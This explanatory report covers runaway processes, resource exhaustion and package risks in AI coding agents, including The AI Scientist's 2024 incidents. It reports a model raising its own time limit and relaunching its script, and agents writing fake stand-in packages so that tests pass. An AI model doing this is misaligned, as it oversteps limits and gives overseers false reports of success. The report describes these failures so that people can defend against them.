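# Runaway Processes and Resource Exhaustion in Code-Writing AI Agents

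## How a coding agent runs commands, and what can run out

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project in a loop. It picks an action, such as reading a file or running a command, receives the result as text, and picks the next action. The commands run on a developer's laptop or a rented server and share its memory, disk and processor with everything else running there. Resource exhaustion happens when they take so much that other programs, or the agent's own, stop working. A runaway process is a program that keeps running, or keeps starting other programs, after it is no longer needed. Both problems are older than AI, and a bug in an ordinary test suite can cause either one without an attacker.

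### From a request to a running program

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the failing tests. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, breaks this request into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The first step already involves all the mechanisms this section covers.

The model takes in text and produces text. It cannot run commands, so the harness, the ordinary software around it, runs them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes this process in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the user's request and a list of tools, including a shell tool that runs typed commands. The model can either write a message to the user, which ends the turn, or make a tool call, which is a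 structured request that names a tool and its arguments. For the shell tool, the arguments include the command, the folder to run it in, and a timeout in milliseconds. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose the model asks to run `pytest`, a common test runner for Python. According to *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the resources agents use, the harness parses the request, starts a new process to do the work, collects the result and returns it to the model. The harness usually runs the command through a shell. In *ParseGap* (2026), a study of eight coding agents, every product handed the approved command text to a system shell, and seven of the eight started a new shell to run it. The shell then starts `pytest`, which may start one worker for each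 processor core, and a test may start a database or a web server. One line of model output can therefore leave dozens of programs running, while the model receives the text they print and perhaps a number that signals success or failure.

### What the new process inherits

A process is a running program together with the memory and open files that the operating system keeps for it. On Linux and macOS, a process starts another by making a copy of itself and loading a different program into the copy. The original is called the parent and the copy is called the child. The harness, the shell, `pytest` and the workers form a process tree.

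The child gets its parent's user identity and working folder. Unless the parent arranges otherwise, it also gets the parent's environment variables, which are named text values that often hold passwords and access keys. The operating system uses the user identity to decide who may open a file, so the test runner can open whatever the developer can, including login keys. This is true whether the developer typed the command or the model wrote it. According to Anthropic's guide, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

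In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and concluded that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the host user. They also ran experiments on three agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Under all three, one process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent (an agent started by another agent) could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

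A harness can pass on fewer environment variables. OpenAI's sample code for developers who build their own harness gives each command only the list of folders where programs are stored, plus any variables specified in the tool call. The command therefore doesn't automatically inherit secrets from the developer's environment, but it can still read the key files in the home folder.

The child process can also use the whole machine's capacity. The kernel, the core of the operating system, grants memory and processor time to whichever process requests them, and a typical developer's machine has no memory cap on individual programs. If the user sets a cap before starting the agent, the agent's children inherit that too, so limits work best when set at the top of the process tree.

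### Processes that outlive their parents

Normally a parent process waits for its child to finish and collects the result. If the parent ends first, the child keeps running as an orphaned process, and the kernel gives it a new parent, usually `init`, the first process on the machine. Background services have long been started this way on purpose, but an agent can easily orphan a process by accident. For example, if tests hang and the timeout expires, the harness might kill only the shell it started, leaving `pytest` and its workers running.

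When Li and colleagues had Claude Code stop a background task, its stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running under `init`. The task's identifier pointed to a wrapper around the process, not to the process itself. This happened in all five runs, which is a small sample (their 95% interval for such a result starts at 57%) but enough to show that a reported stop does not prove that the process stopped. Codex CLI ended its task cleanly by sending the equivalent of Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. These results are for particular versions of the products.

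OpenAI's sample code uses a known remedy. It starts each command in a process group, which is a set of processes that can receive one signal together. It then waits for all the processes in the group to finish, and kills them if they haven't finished by the timeout, which is at most ten seconds. A program can still escape by moving itself into a new group, as programs designed to run in the background commonly do.

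### What happens when something runs out

A shortage of processor time is the mildest case, because the kernel shares the processor among the programs that need it and they only run more slowly. Running out of disk space, room for new processes or memory can make programs fail.

When a disk fills up, the next write to it fails, whichever program attempts it. A developer's editor may be unable to save a file because a test's log has filled the disk. Killing the test generally does not help much, because its files remain until someone deletes them.

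The kernel also limits how many processes can exist at once, often with a lower limit for each user. Once the agent's processes reach the limit, that user's other programs can't start new processes either. A developer may then be unable to open a new terminal to fix the problem. A fork bomb, a program whose copies start more copies, reaches the limit within seconds. In 2024, The AI Scientist, an automated research system, accidentally caused a similar growth in processes.

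Linux usually lets programs reserve more memory than the machine has, assuming that they will not use it all. A shortage therefore appears only when a program tries to use memory it has already reserved. The kernel first reclaims what it can and moves idle data to disk if space is set aside for that (swap), and the machine may become so slow that it seems to have frozen. If this does not free enough memory, the kernel runs its out-of-memory killer. Linux MM's *OOM Killer*, a page on the wiki of the kernel's memory developers, says the killer's job is to "sacrifice one or more processes" when all else fails.

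The choice of victim follows a formula. The Linux kernel's *oom* patch, in which the developer David Rientjes rewrote the rule, gives each process a score of roughly

score = 1000 × (its data in memory and swap) ÷ (memory and swap available) + adjustment

where the adjustment is a number between −1000 and +1000 that lets the user or an administrator shield a process or offer it up. The highest score loses. The aim is to free the most memory with one kill, and the formula contains nothing about who caused the shortage.

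Suppose a machine has 16 GB of memory and no swap. A data-analysis session with unsaved work holds 5 GB and scores about 310. An agent's test run has started twenty workers that hold half a gigabyte each. Together the workers hold 10 GB, twice as much as the analysis session, but the kernel scores each process separately, so each worker scores only about 31. When memory runs out, the kernel kills the analysis session and the tests continue. The older rule was worse. It counted memory that programs had reserved but not used, and, as Rientjes noted, it sometimes picked the whole desktop environment instead of the program that was using too much memory.

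Li and colleagues conclude from analysis, without testing it, that an unrelated shortage can also kill the harness in the middle of a task. A harness killed this way can leave its running commands behind as orphans. Docker is a widely used system for running programs in containers (isolated environments on a shared kernel). Its manual page, *Resource constraints*, similarly warns that any process may be killed, including Docker, and that killing the wrong one can bring down the entire system. Docker adjusts the score of its own central process for this reason.

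Then there is money. Every query to the model costs some, and no limit in the kernel covers it.

### Reach and quantity

A sandbox enforces limits on which files, network addresses and other programs a process can reach. A resource limit enforces a cap on how much of a resource the process can use. These are separate mechanisms, and having one does not guarantee the other, although people often treat sandboxing as a complete solution.

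According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start, and by default lets them write to the project folder and a folder for temporary files. Its settings cover paths, network domains and credentials, but include no cap on memory, disk space or the number of processes. Zed, which makes a code editor with its own agent, also describes its terminal sandbox in terms of file writes and network access.

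A test inside such a sandbox might have a bug that makes it write to a log file in the project folder in an endless loop. The sandbox is working as intended when it allows these writes, because the project folder is the one place where the process is supposed to write. But the folder is on the same disk as the rest of the developer's work, and at 200 megabytes a second the test uses up 100 gigabytes of free space in a little over eight minutes.

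It is easy to make the same mistake about containers, because a program inside one sees its own file system and seems to have a small machine to itself. By default, Docker sets no resource constraints on a container, so it can use as much memory and processor time as the host's kernel allows. People can also make the opposite mistake of treating resource limits as isolation. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* warns that cgroups, the Linux feature for counting and capping what a set of processes uses, are not a security barrier. A process with a strict memory cap and no sandbox can still delete the user's home folder, because doing so takes very little memory.

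### "Unsafe by default"

A system is unsafe by default when protection is off, optional or absent unless the user acts. The term describes the system as shipped, not how often something goes wrong.

All the variants occur among coding agents. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, if a component the sandbox needs is missing, commands run unsandboxed unless the user has changed another setting. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, found that some have no built-in sandbox. *Ring-0 by Default* found that none of the three agents it examined offered a memory limit or a tool to report memory use. A user can still impose a cap from outside, for instance by running the agent in a container with a memory limit, but has to know that this is necessary. OpenAI's *Local shell* guide tells developers always to sandbox execution or filter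 commands first, but its sample harness has a timeout and no sandbox.

### What an agent changes

A developer who types `pytest` by hand starts a process with the same identity, the same access to files and the same lack of a memory cap as one started by an agent. People have been filling their own disks with runaway logs for decades. Giving commands this much freedom has worked tolerably because a person usually chose the command, had often run it before, and was there when it misbehaved.

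An agent weakens each of those conditions. It writes new commands as it works. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the tools that a harness supplies from the code that an agent creates, runs and revises during a task, such as throwaway scripts and tests. Nobody has run that code before, so nobody knows what resources it will use. Past runs of the same task are also a poor guide to what the next run will use. When Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three entirely different solutions.

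A coding agent also tries again after a failure. Zheng and colleagues counted a retry group whenever an agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. They found such groups in 28 of 33 tasks with one model and in 108 of 111 with another, and the longest had 56 repetitions. Some of this is probably normal in programming, since people rerun their tests constantly. But if each attempt leaves a server running or a large file behind, they accumulate with every retry.

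The agent may do all this with nobody watching. Anthropic defines agentic coding as a way of working in which the user can watch, redirect or "step away". The median task that Zheng and colleagues measured took about eight minutes, but longer jobs can run for hours. A developer at the keyboard notices the loud fan and sticking cursor and presses Ctrl-C. The model receives only the text that its commands print, and a machine running out of memory may print nothing until a process dies.

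## The AI Scientist's runaway experiments in 2024

The AI Scientist is a system in which a language model does machine-learning research from start to finish. It proposes an experiment, edits the code, runs it and writes a paper about the result. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and academic researchers in Britain and Canada released it in August 2024. The experiments ran unattended, and some went wrong. The paper *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of problems in a paragraph headed "Safe Code Execution".

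### How the system ran its experiments

The system starts from a template, a small set of working files that includes a training script called `experiment.py`. Lu and colleagues used three templates, which train a generator of two-dimensional shapes, a small language model on texts such as Shakespeare, and a network on modular arithmetic.

The model first generates ideas for changing the template and drops those that are too close to published work. It then works through Aider, an open-source coding assistant, which plans experiments and edits `experiment.py` for each one. The harness runs the edited script and, if it fails or takes too long, returns the error to Aider, which can change the code and try again up to four times. If the script succeeds, Aider takes notes on the results and moves on to the next experiment, up to five in all. The system then plots the results, writes the paper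 and has a model review it.

Lu and colleagues tried four language models on the three templates. Their tables list a total of 616 ideas and 290 completed papers, at roughly $10 to $15 per paper. A batch of about fifty ideas took around twelve hours on a machine with eight graphics processors, and nobody had to approve a script before it ran.

Each attempt had a time limit of two hours, so an idea with five experiments and five attempts at each could in principle take fifty hours. Lu and colleagues mention no cap on memory, disk space or the number of processes, and they acknowledge "minimal direct sandboxing in the code".

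### The script that relaunched itself

In one run, the model edited `experiment.py` so that the script started another copy of itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about unexpected AI behaviour, reports that the added line used `os.system`, a Python function that passes a command to the shell. Each copy ran the same file, so each one that reached the line started another. Because `os.system` waits for its command to finish, the older copies stayed in memory while the newer ones ran. Lu and colleagues report that the number of Python processes grew uncontrollably until someone stepped in.

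The model's instructions may explain how this happened. A user's copy of the prompt from *perform_experiments.py*, the part of the harness that runs the experiments, includes the sentence "After you complete each change, we will run the command", followed by the command that starts `experiment.py`. The next line, in capitals, requires the proposed change to use this command format. The developers meant that the harness would run the command and that the edited script had to work with it, but a model could easily take the line as an instruction to put the command into its change. In a screenshot that Sakana AI published with its announcement, the model explained that its edit would start the next experiment automatically once the current one had finished. The harness already did that, so the edit was redundant. It caused a runaway because the model had put the command in `experiment.py`, the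 same file that the command starts.

A cap on the number of processes would have stopped the runaway script. A small training script needs a few processes, or perhaps a few dozen if it loads data in parallel. With a cap of 100, the script would soon have received an error when it tried to start another, and the rest of the machine could have kept running. The two-hour limit was a poor substitute because the released harness kills only the process it started, so later copies can keep running as orphans.

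Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a container with restricted internet access and storage limits, but they did not recommend a limit on processes. A container would have made the cleanup easier, since stopping it stops everything inside. With Docker's default settings, however, it would not have stopped the number of processes from growing.

### A checkpoint at every update step

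In another run of The AI Scientist, the model edited the code to save a checkpoint after every update step, and the files took up nearly a terabyte. A checkpoint stores a model's parameters partway through training, so that a researcher can resume training or examine the model at that point. Each update step makes one small adjustment to those parameters.

The space needed is simply the number of saved steps times the size of each file. Lu and colleagues give neither number, but illustrative figures show how quickly the total grows:

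10,000 steps × 100 MB per checkpoint = 1,000,000 MB = 1 TB

A file of 100 MB is not large for this purpose. A network with about eight million parameters produces a file of roughly 100 MB if each parameter takes four bytes and the file also stores the two extra numbers per parameter that a common training method needs to resume. With the same figures, saving every thousandth step would use 1 GB. Overwriting a single file each time would use 100 MB, however long the training ran.

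Frequent saving can make sense in research. The arithmetic template exists to study "grokking", in which a network's accuracy on new examples improves dramatically long after it has learned its training examples. Researchers who want to see what changes inside the network at that point need snapshots from before and after, but they don't know in advance when it will happen. This is only a guess at why the terabyte run saved so often, because Lu and colleagues do not identify the template or the idea behind it.

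The time limit gives little protection, because an ordinary solid-state drive can write a terabyte in two hours, at about 139 MB per second. The run needed a cap on total storage, which Lu and colleagues recommended. A cap on the size of individual files would not have helped, since each file was presumably small. With the illustrative figures and a total quota of 50 GB, the script would have failed at the 501st checkpoint, and Aider would have received an error that it could fix by saving less often.

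### Edits to the time limit

When some experiments exceeded the two-hour limit, the model tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Dharna and colleagues show one such edit, which changed the limit from two hours to four. The effect of such an edit depends on where the limit was located.

In the released code, the harness sets the time limit. It runs `experiment.py` as a separate process and kills it after 7,200 seconds. Aider edits `experiment.py`, and changing a number there does not change the harness's limit. However, the screenshot of the edit shows a time check inside `experiment.py`, and the released templates have no such check. An earlier version of the system may have kept its limit in that file, or the model may have added the check itself. Chris Lu, one of the lead authors, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attempts to extend the limit were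 unsuccessful, which fits a limit enforced by the harness.

Chris Lu also told The Stack that the prompts never mentioned the limit. The model received it only when a run timed out and the harness returned a message with the number of seconds. Many programmers respond to such a message by raising the limit, and at least one outside user of The AI Scientist did so. 大嶋 (Oshima), in the August 2024 walkthrough *AI Scientist 実際に動かした中身の解説*, ran the released code on a slower graphics processor and found that the harness was killing experiments. The walkthrough advises readers with the same problem to raise the limit from 7,200 seconds to something like 21,600, or six hours. Even the unmodified training script appears to have been too slow for the two-hour limit on that machine, since the logged training times total almost two and a half hours if the runs were sequential.

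Oshima was entitled to change the setting, of course. The model was not, but nothing in its instructions told it so.

A time limit holds if a separate process enforces it and the experiment cannot change that process or its settings. The released design mostly meets these conditions, but without a sandbox, a running script could write to the harness's files. Telling the model what it may do when time runs out also helps. *CodeScientist* (2025), a later system for automated experiments, has the same 7,200-second limit, but its prompt states the limit and explains that the run will end there. The prompt includes instructions to respond by using less data, such as half of the training set, and to note the change. The container enforces the limit even if the model does not follow these instructions.

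### Unfamiliar libraries

The model also occasionally imported Python libraries unfamiliar to the developers. An experiment may well need a new library, for example to compute a new metric or draw a new kind of plot. But an imported library's code runs with the same permissions as the experiment, and installing a library from the internet adds the risk of getting a malicious one. Lu and colleagues do not name the libraries or report any damage from them. Oshima saw the model install one new library after another, and recommended Docker for that reason.

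A fixed set of libraries and no network access during experiments would have prevented this. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a research system, has both by default. Its container includes more than 80 scientific packages, its harness checks every import against a list of permitted ones, and network access is turned off before the experiment starts.

The same system would have caught the relaunching script, because it rejects code that calls `os.system`. It also limits memory to 8 GB and by default ends a run after five to ten minutes, but its listed resource limits do not include disk space. At the rate in the checkpoint example, a script could write about 83 GB in ten minutes, although files inside the container would be deleted with it when the run ended.

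### What the missing guardrails made possible

Lu and colleagues also saw benefits in the lack of guardrails. They had forgotten to create the output folder in the arithmetic template, and the model fixed the resulting error in every run that produced a paper. They were also pleased with results and plots that differed a good deal from anything in the templates.

This is a fair point in favour of letting a model edit code freely, but it is weaker evidence of reliable repair, because "every run" covers only the successful runs. On that template, 180 ideas passed the novelty check and 104 became papers. Lu and colleagues do not report how many of the other 76 failed because of the missing folder.

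Caps on storage and processes would have stopped the two runaway experiments without preventing the repair, because creating a folder inside the project takes hardly any disk space and no additional long-running processes. A rule allowing the model to change only certain lines of the script, however, might well have prevented both the repair and the unexpected plots.

### Evasion or ordinary bugs

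Some readers took these events as early signs of an AI escaping control. According to a familiar argument in AI safety, a system pursuing almost any goal benefits from more resources and from not being stopped. Here a model had apparently launched copies of itself, filled a disk and extended its own deadline. Lu and colleagues wrote that bypassing the experimenter's constraints has potential implications for AI safety. In its announcement, Sakana AI described the modified and relaunched script as the system's attempt to increase its chance of success. Chris Lu similarly told The Stack that relaunching the script, setting system alarms and editing the timeout were all ways of getting around the two-hour limit.

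The other reading is that these were ordinary bugs in code that ran with few limits. Chris Lu also supported this reading. He told The Stack that the model "was just trying to debug issues" or implement its ideas, and that it wasn't aware of the constraints. Peter Garraghan, a computer scientist at Lancaster University, told The Stack that the scenario could arise without a language model, and that the risks were those of any system with extensive privileges.

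The checkpoints and the libraries fit the second reading much better. A disk full of checkpoints gave the model no advantage and put its experiment at risk.

The case of the relaunching script is less clear. The script launched new copies of itself, not of the language model, so this was not an AI reproducing itself. A relaunched script could in principle outlast the time limit as an orphaned process, which makes Chris Lu's account possible. But the model's explanation mentioned only starting the next experiment, and restarting a script from the beginning would not continue the work that the limit cut off. The system alarms are also ambiguous. A Python alarm interrupts a program after a chosen time, so the alarms may have been meant to stop the program cleanly before the limit.

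Evasion is a more plausible explanation for the relaunching edit if a timeout message came just before it. Otherwise, the confusing prompt is probably enough to explain the edit. Outsiders cannot check whether there was such a message, because no run in the released logs appears to match the screenshots.

The edits to the time limit are the best evidence for evasion, because the model tried to raise the limit after learning that it existed. But the model treated the timeout as an error to fix and openly described what it was doing, and the developers had not told it that the limit was a rule.

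Overall, ordinary bugs explain more of what Lu and colleagues reported than deliberate evasion does. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that treats a limit as an error to fix may remove any limit it can change, and the effect on the machine is the same whether or not the agent meant to evade anything.

Lu and colleagues write that these failures happened "in one run", "in some cases" and "occasionally", but give no counts. They do not name the models involved or say whether the failures occurred among the 616 ideas in their tables or earlier, during development. Their account shows that such failures can happen, but it is not enough to estimate how often.

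### Later versions and later accounts

The code for *The AI Scientist* was published with a warning about dangerous packages, web access and the spawning of processes, and with instructions to run the system in a container. Users had to set up the container themselves. The repository includes a Docker image contributed by a community member, but the sample commands for starting it set no limit on memory, processes or disk space. The second version's repository has a similar warning, including about unintended processes, and a request to run the system in a sandbox such as a Docker container.

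The second version no longer needs a human-written template. The model writes the first script itself, then explores many variations in a branching search. One of the resulting papers scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference.

*Nature* published an account of both versions in March 2026. The preprint, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), still describes the sandboxing as minimal. It recounts three of the four events again and now recommends limits on process usage as well as storage. A process limit would have stopped the relaunching script, but it was still a recommendation for whoever runs the system.

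Dharna and colleagues describe these events differently in their August 2026 collection, although two of them, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, had also worked on The AI Scientist. In their account, the system ran its code in a "controlled sandbox" and tried "sneaky ways" to run it for longer. They include the relaunching script and the edited time limit but leave out the checkpoints and the libraries, the two events that least resemble evasion. They also write that the relaunching script eventually crashed, whereas the 2024 paper reports that someone had to intervene. Both could be true if a person cleaned up after the crash.

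The two descriptions of the sandbox are harder to reconcile, unless "sandbox" in the later account means little more than a separate working folder and a timer. The 2024 sources are closer to the events and suggest that little sandboxing was in place. Lu and colleagues described minimal sandboxing and recommended strict sandboxing to anyone running the system, and Sakana AI's announcement presented sandboxing as a way to mitigate the problems. The relaunching script and the terabyte of checkpoints ran into no cap on processes or storage, so the case is not evidence that a model can break out of a working sandbox.

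## Unfamiliar and non-existent software libraries

When coding agents find that a library is missing, they routinely install it and its dependencies, usually without anyone reading the code first. The AI Scientist's unfamiliar imports are an example of this practice.

### What an install command does

A script that contains `import sklearn` stops with an error if Python cannot find a module of that name. The agent then has to work out which package to install, and packages often have different names from their modules. The `sklearn` module comes from a package called `scikit-learn`, but there is also an obsolete package called `sklearn`. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that the obsolete package still gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from developers who want `scikit-learn`.

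Next, the agent runs `pip install scikit-learn`. The installer, pip, looks up the name in PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, chooses a version, and reads the list of other packages that version needs. Those may need further packages, so pip works through a whole dependency tree, which can be large. Bagmar and Saraf cite a finding that installing an average package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, means trusting 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers.

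Some packages run their own code during installation. A Python package may include a script called `setup.py`, and an npm package may have an install hook, a command the installer runs automatically. This code has the same permissions as the agent's other commands, and it runs before the agent imports anything.

Finally, pip writes the files into an environment, a folder of packages that multiple programs can share. Unless the task has its own environment, the agent may change packages that the developer's other projects need.

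### What can go wrong

The mildest harm is a broken environment. A Python environment normally holds one version of each package. If a new library needs an older version of NumPy, pip replaces the installed one, and a project that needs the newer version may fail the next time someone runs it. pip prints a warning about such conflicts, but it goes to the agent rather than the developer.

If an agent installs a library by command and doesn't record the version, the next person to run the code may get a different version, which can make the results impossible to reproduce. This problem existed long before agents. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks did not document their external dependencies.

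Matter's own experiments used small projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a private server. The agents usually wrote a stand-in for the missing package so that the tests would pass, and the harnesses mostly recorded a successful setup. In SetupX, a harness for setting up projects, Qwen3.5 Plus did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it and in 15 of 24 runs where the prompt explicitly forbade it. An analysis that used such a stand-in would report numbers that didn't come from the real library.

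Installs also waste disk space and time. Large machine-learning libraries can take up several gigabytes in each environment, and a failed attempt often leads to another download. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) describe an experiment in which an agent working on a project for an old version of Java tried successively older releases of the Kotlin language until one worked. In one run it also downloaded another Java development kit.

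The most serious harm is hostile code, which can come from a genuine package as well as a fake one. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes an attack in August 2026 on an npm package with 671,000 downloads a month. The project's automated release process installed dependencies for an attacker's copy of the code, and the attacker's install hook ran with permission to publish. The attacker then released ten malicious versions under the package's name.

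### Names that models invent

Models also recommend packages that do not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of this in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that a model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. To find the recommended packages, the researchers collected install commands and asked each model which packages its code and the original task needed. They then compared the package names with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

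Spracklen and colleagues found that 19.7% of 2.23 million package names generated by language models did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. When the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the package names against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.63%, nearly identical to GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, far below the 2024 average for open models.

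Although the prompts were identical, the results are not strictly comparable. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models for lists. An earlier version of the study counted some correct module names as invented packages, and correcting this and smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so they may have been in the newer models' training data.

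The drop for open models is partly due to their larger size. DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, while nearly all the open models tested in 2024 had 34 billion or fewer. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with under two billion parameters, and found that they invented 24.7% of the Python package names they gave. Adding retrieved reference material to the prompt cut this to 11.5%.

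So the problem has shrunk a lot for anyone who has moved from a small open model to a large one. The measurements show little change for users of the best commercial models, but they do not include the newest models or agents that can look up names.

### When someone registers an invented name

An invented package name does little harm until someone registers it. The installer reports that the package does not exist, and the agent loses a step or two. Once someone publishes a package under that name, the same command succeeds and may run whatever code the publisher put there. Security researchers call deliberately registering such names slopsquatting. Anyone can do it with little effort, and the repeated errors that Spracklen and colleagues found make it easier to choose which names to register.

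In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, reports finding many projects that referred to a non-existent npm package called `react-codeshift`. The name combines `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, which are both real tools. Eriksen traced it to a batch of 47 model-written skill files, which are instructions that agents load for particular kinds of work. Someone had added them to a public repository in October 2025, and others had copied them. By the time Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, 237 repositories contained it.

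Eriksen's package was an empty placeholder. After a first-day burst from automated scanners and mirrors, it got one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. This is plausible, but the counts cover only five days and do not show who downloaded the package.

In this case, the files supplied the library's name, so the agents did not have to invent it. Models are poor at questioning a name they are given. When a prompt in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked for help with a non-existent npm package, 16 of 17 models went along with the request, and one supplied an install command and made-up options.

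Churilov also measured how often people register invented names. Of 2,282 such names, 25 were on a registry within about six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed, and Churilov did not inspect 22 others. If the registered names come up about as often as the rest, roughly one package mention in 2,000 (about 4.5% × 1.1%) would lead to a package published under an invented name, and only some of those packages would be malicious.

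*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 code changes submitted by agents added a new dependency. This figure understates how often agents install packages, because it excludes those that an agent installs while working but does not include in the final change.

### Agents that can look names up

An agent can search a registry before it installs anything, and this seems to help. For *Slopsquatting*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, Park manually tested coding agents on the ten tasks for which 2025 models had invented the most package names. The agents invented about half as many names as the models alone. Cursor, an agent that Park had connected to live web search and current documentation, did even better but still made a few errors. These results can't be used to estimate how often agents invent names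 in everyday work, because there were only ten tasks and they were chosen to be hard.

Sharma and colleagues tested newer agents on 60 tasks across six package systems, running each task three times. They built the tasks around very popular packages and counted outdated versions, not invented package names. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the intended package, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

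Much of the variation came from the tools. Neither agent declared an outdated version in Python or JavaScript, where the usual install commands look up the latest release. Both declared outdated versions in every run with GitHub Actions, where projects list reusable build steps in a file and no install command looks up the latest release. DeepSeek also rejected some correct information. In one run, when told of a real release newer than its training data, it wrote in its reasoning that "v7 doesn't exist".

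Bagmar and Saraf found that none of the four harnesses they tested automatically verified packages before installation, so checking is still mostly left to the model. They put wrong package names into the setup files of sample projects and ran nine combinations of harness and model. The agents caught obvious misspellings such as `tranformers` almost every time. With plausible variants, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 made no mistakes in 30 runs, but Cursor tried to install the misnamed package in 28 of 30. When the files specified versions with published security flaws, all nine combinations installed them every time.

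### Defences and their gaps

A separate environment for each task prevents an agent from breaking other projects, and deleting it afterwards frees most of the disk space it used. But a Python virtual environment is only a folder with its own set of packages, so code that runs during installation can still read the developer's home folder unless a sandbox blocks it.

Pinning makes an installation repeatable. A lock file lists the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the package file. The installer rejects any file whose hash does not match, so nobody can quietly replace a package. A hash cannot show that the package was a good choice, and an agent that pins a malicious package will install it every time. Pinned versions also need updating as people find flaws in them. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026)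 reports that 2.46% of the dependencies introduced by agents had known vulnerabilities when they were added, compared with 1.64% of those introduced by people.

Some teams refuse new releases for a set period, such as a week. This gives others time to discover an attack like the one in August 2026. The delay doesn't protect against a malicious package published months earlier under an invented name, and it can hold up urgent security fixes. It also conflicts with YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, which blocks an agent's edits when they name a non-existent package or exclude the latest release. YUL corrected more than 90% of the outdated choices in their test, but it would steer the agent towards the latest release even if that release were malicious.

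An allowlist or an internal mirror, which is a private registry of approved packages, gives stronger protection against invented names, because installing a package with an invented name fails even if someone has registered that name publicly. Approved packages can still contain flaws, and someone has to review requests for new ones. This protection works only if the agent can't use other registries. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, project files pointed to an untrusted registry on the same machine, and eight of the nine combinations installed from it in most runs.

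Blocking an install can also lead to the stand-ins that Matter observed, so the agent needs an acceptable way to fail. In Matter's simple harness, a direct rule against stand-ins and a clear way to stop and report the problem eliminated them in all 16 runs with two models.

*Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that combines several of these defences. The system designed three psychology studies and wrote the code to analyse their data, with the analysis stage running for about eight and a half hours per study on average. Before installing a library, it checks the name against lists of permitted and forbidden packages, looks for misspellings, and examines the library's popularity, publisher, description and release history. It repeats these checks for every package in the dependency tree and installs the packages in isolated virtual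 environments.

Checks on popularity and release history would probably have flagged `react-codeshift` soon after Eriksen registered it. They are less useful against a malicious update to a popular package, and they may reject a good new library. Wehr and colleagues do not give the thresholds or say how many packages the system rejected, so it is hard to judge how well the checks work.

The system also has hard limits on running time and storage. Its coding agent can choose a longer timeout for slow analyses, but only up to a fixed ceiling. However, Wehr and colleagues list no cap on the number of processes.

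## Approval prompts and optional sandboxes on developers' machines

In 2025, coding agents moved from research hardware to personal computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released an agent that runs in a terminal on the developer's machine, which may also hold their email, photographs and unfinished work. These agents had two kinds of protection at release or soon after: approval prompts, which ask the user to allow a command before it runs, and operating-system sandboxes.

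### At the moment a command runs

Suppose an agent requests to run `pytest`. The harness first compares the command's text with a list of rules, which can allow the command, forbid it or require a prompt. If a prompt is required, the harness shows the user the text and waits. Once the user approves, the command starts, and the harness does not prompt again however long the command runs.

*Harness Engineering*, which compared the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026, describes approval rules that vary a good deal between agents. Codex CLI matches the first words of a command, such as `git status`. Mistral Vibe approves simple reading commands like `ls` without asking. OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project folder. It asks about files outside the folder and about `.env` files (which often hold passwords), and it also asks when the agent seems to be stuck in a loop.

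Few of these rules concern resource use. One that does is in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, which refuses a short list of catastrophic commands, including fork bombs, even when the user has turned all prompts off. This stops a fork bomb that the agent types as a command. It would probably not have stopped the relaunching script in The AI Scientist, because the usual command started `experiment.py` and the line that started more copies was inside the file.

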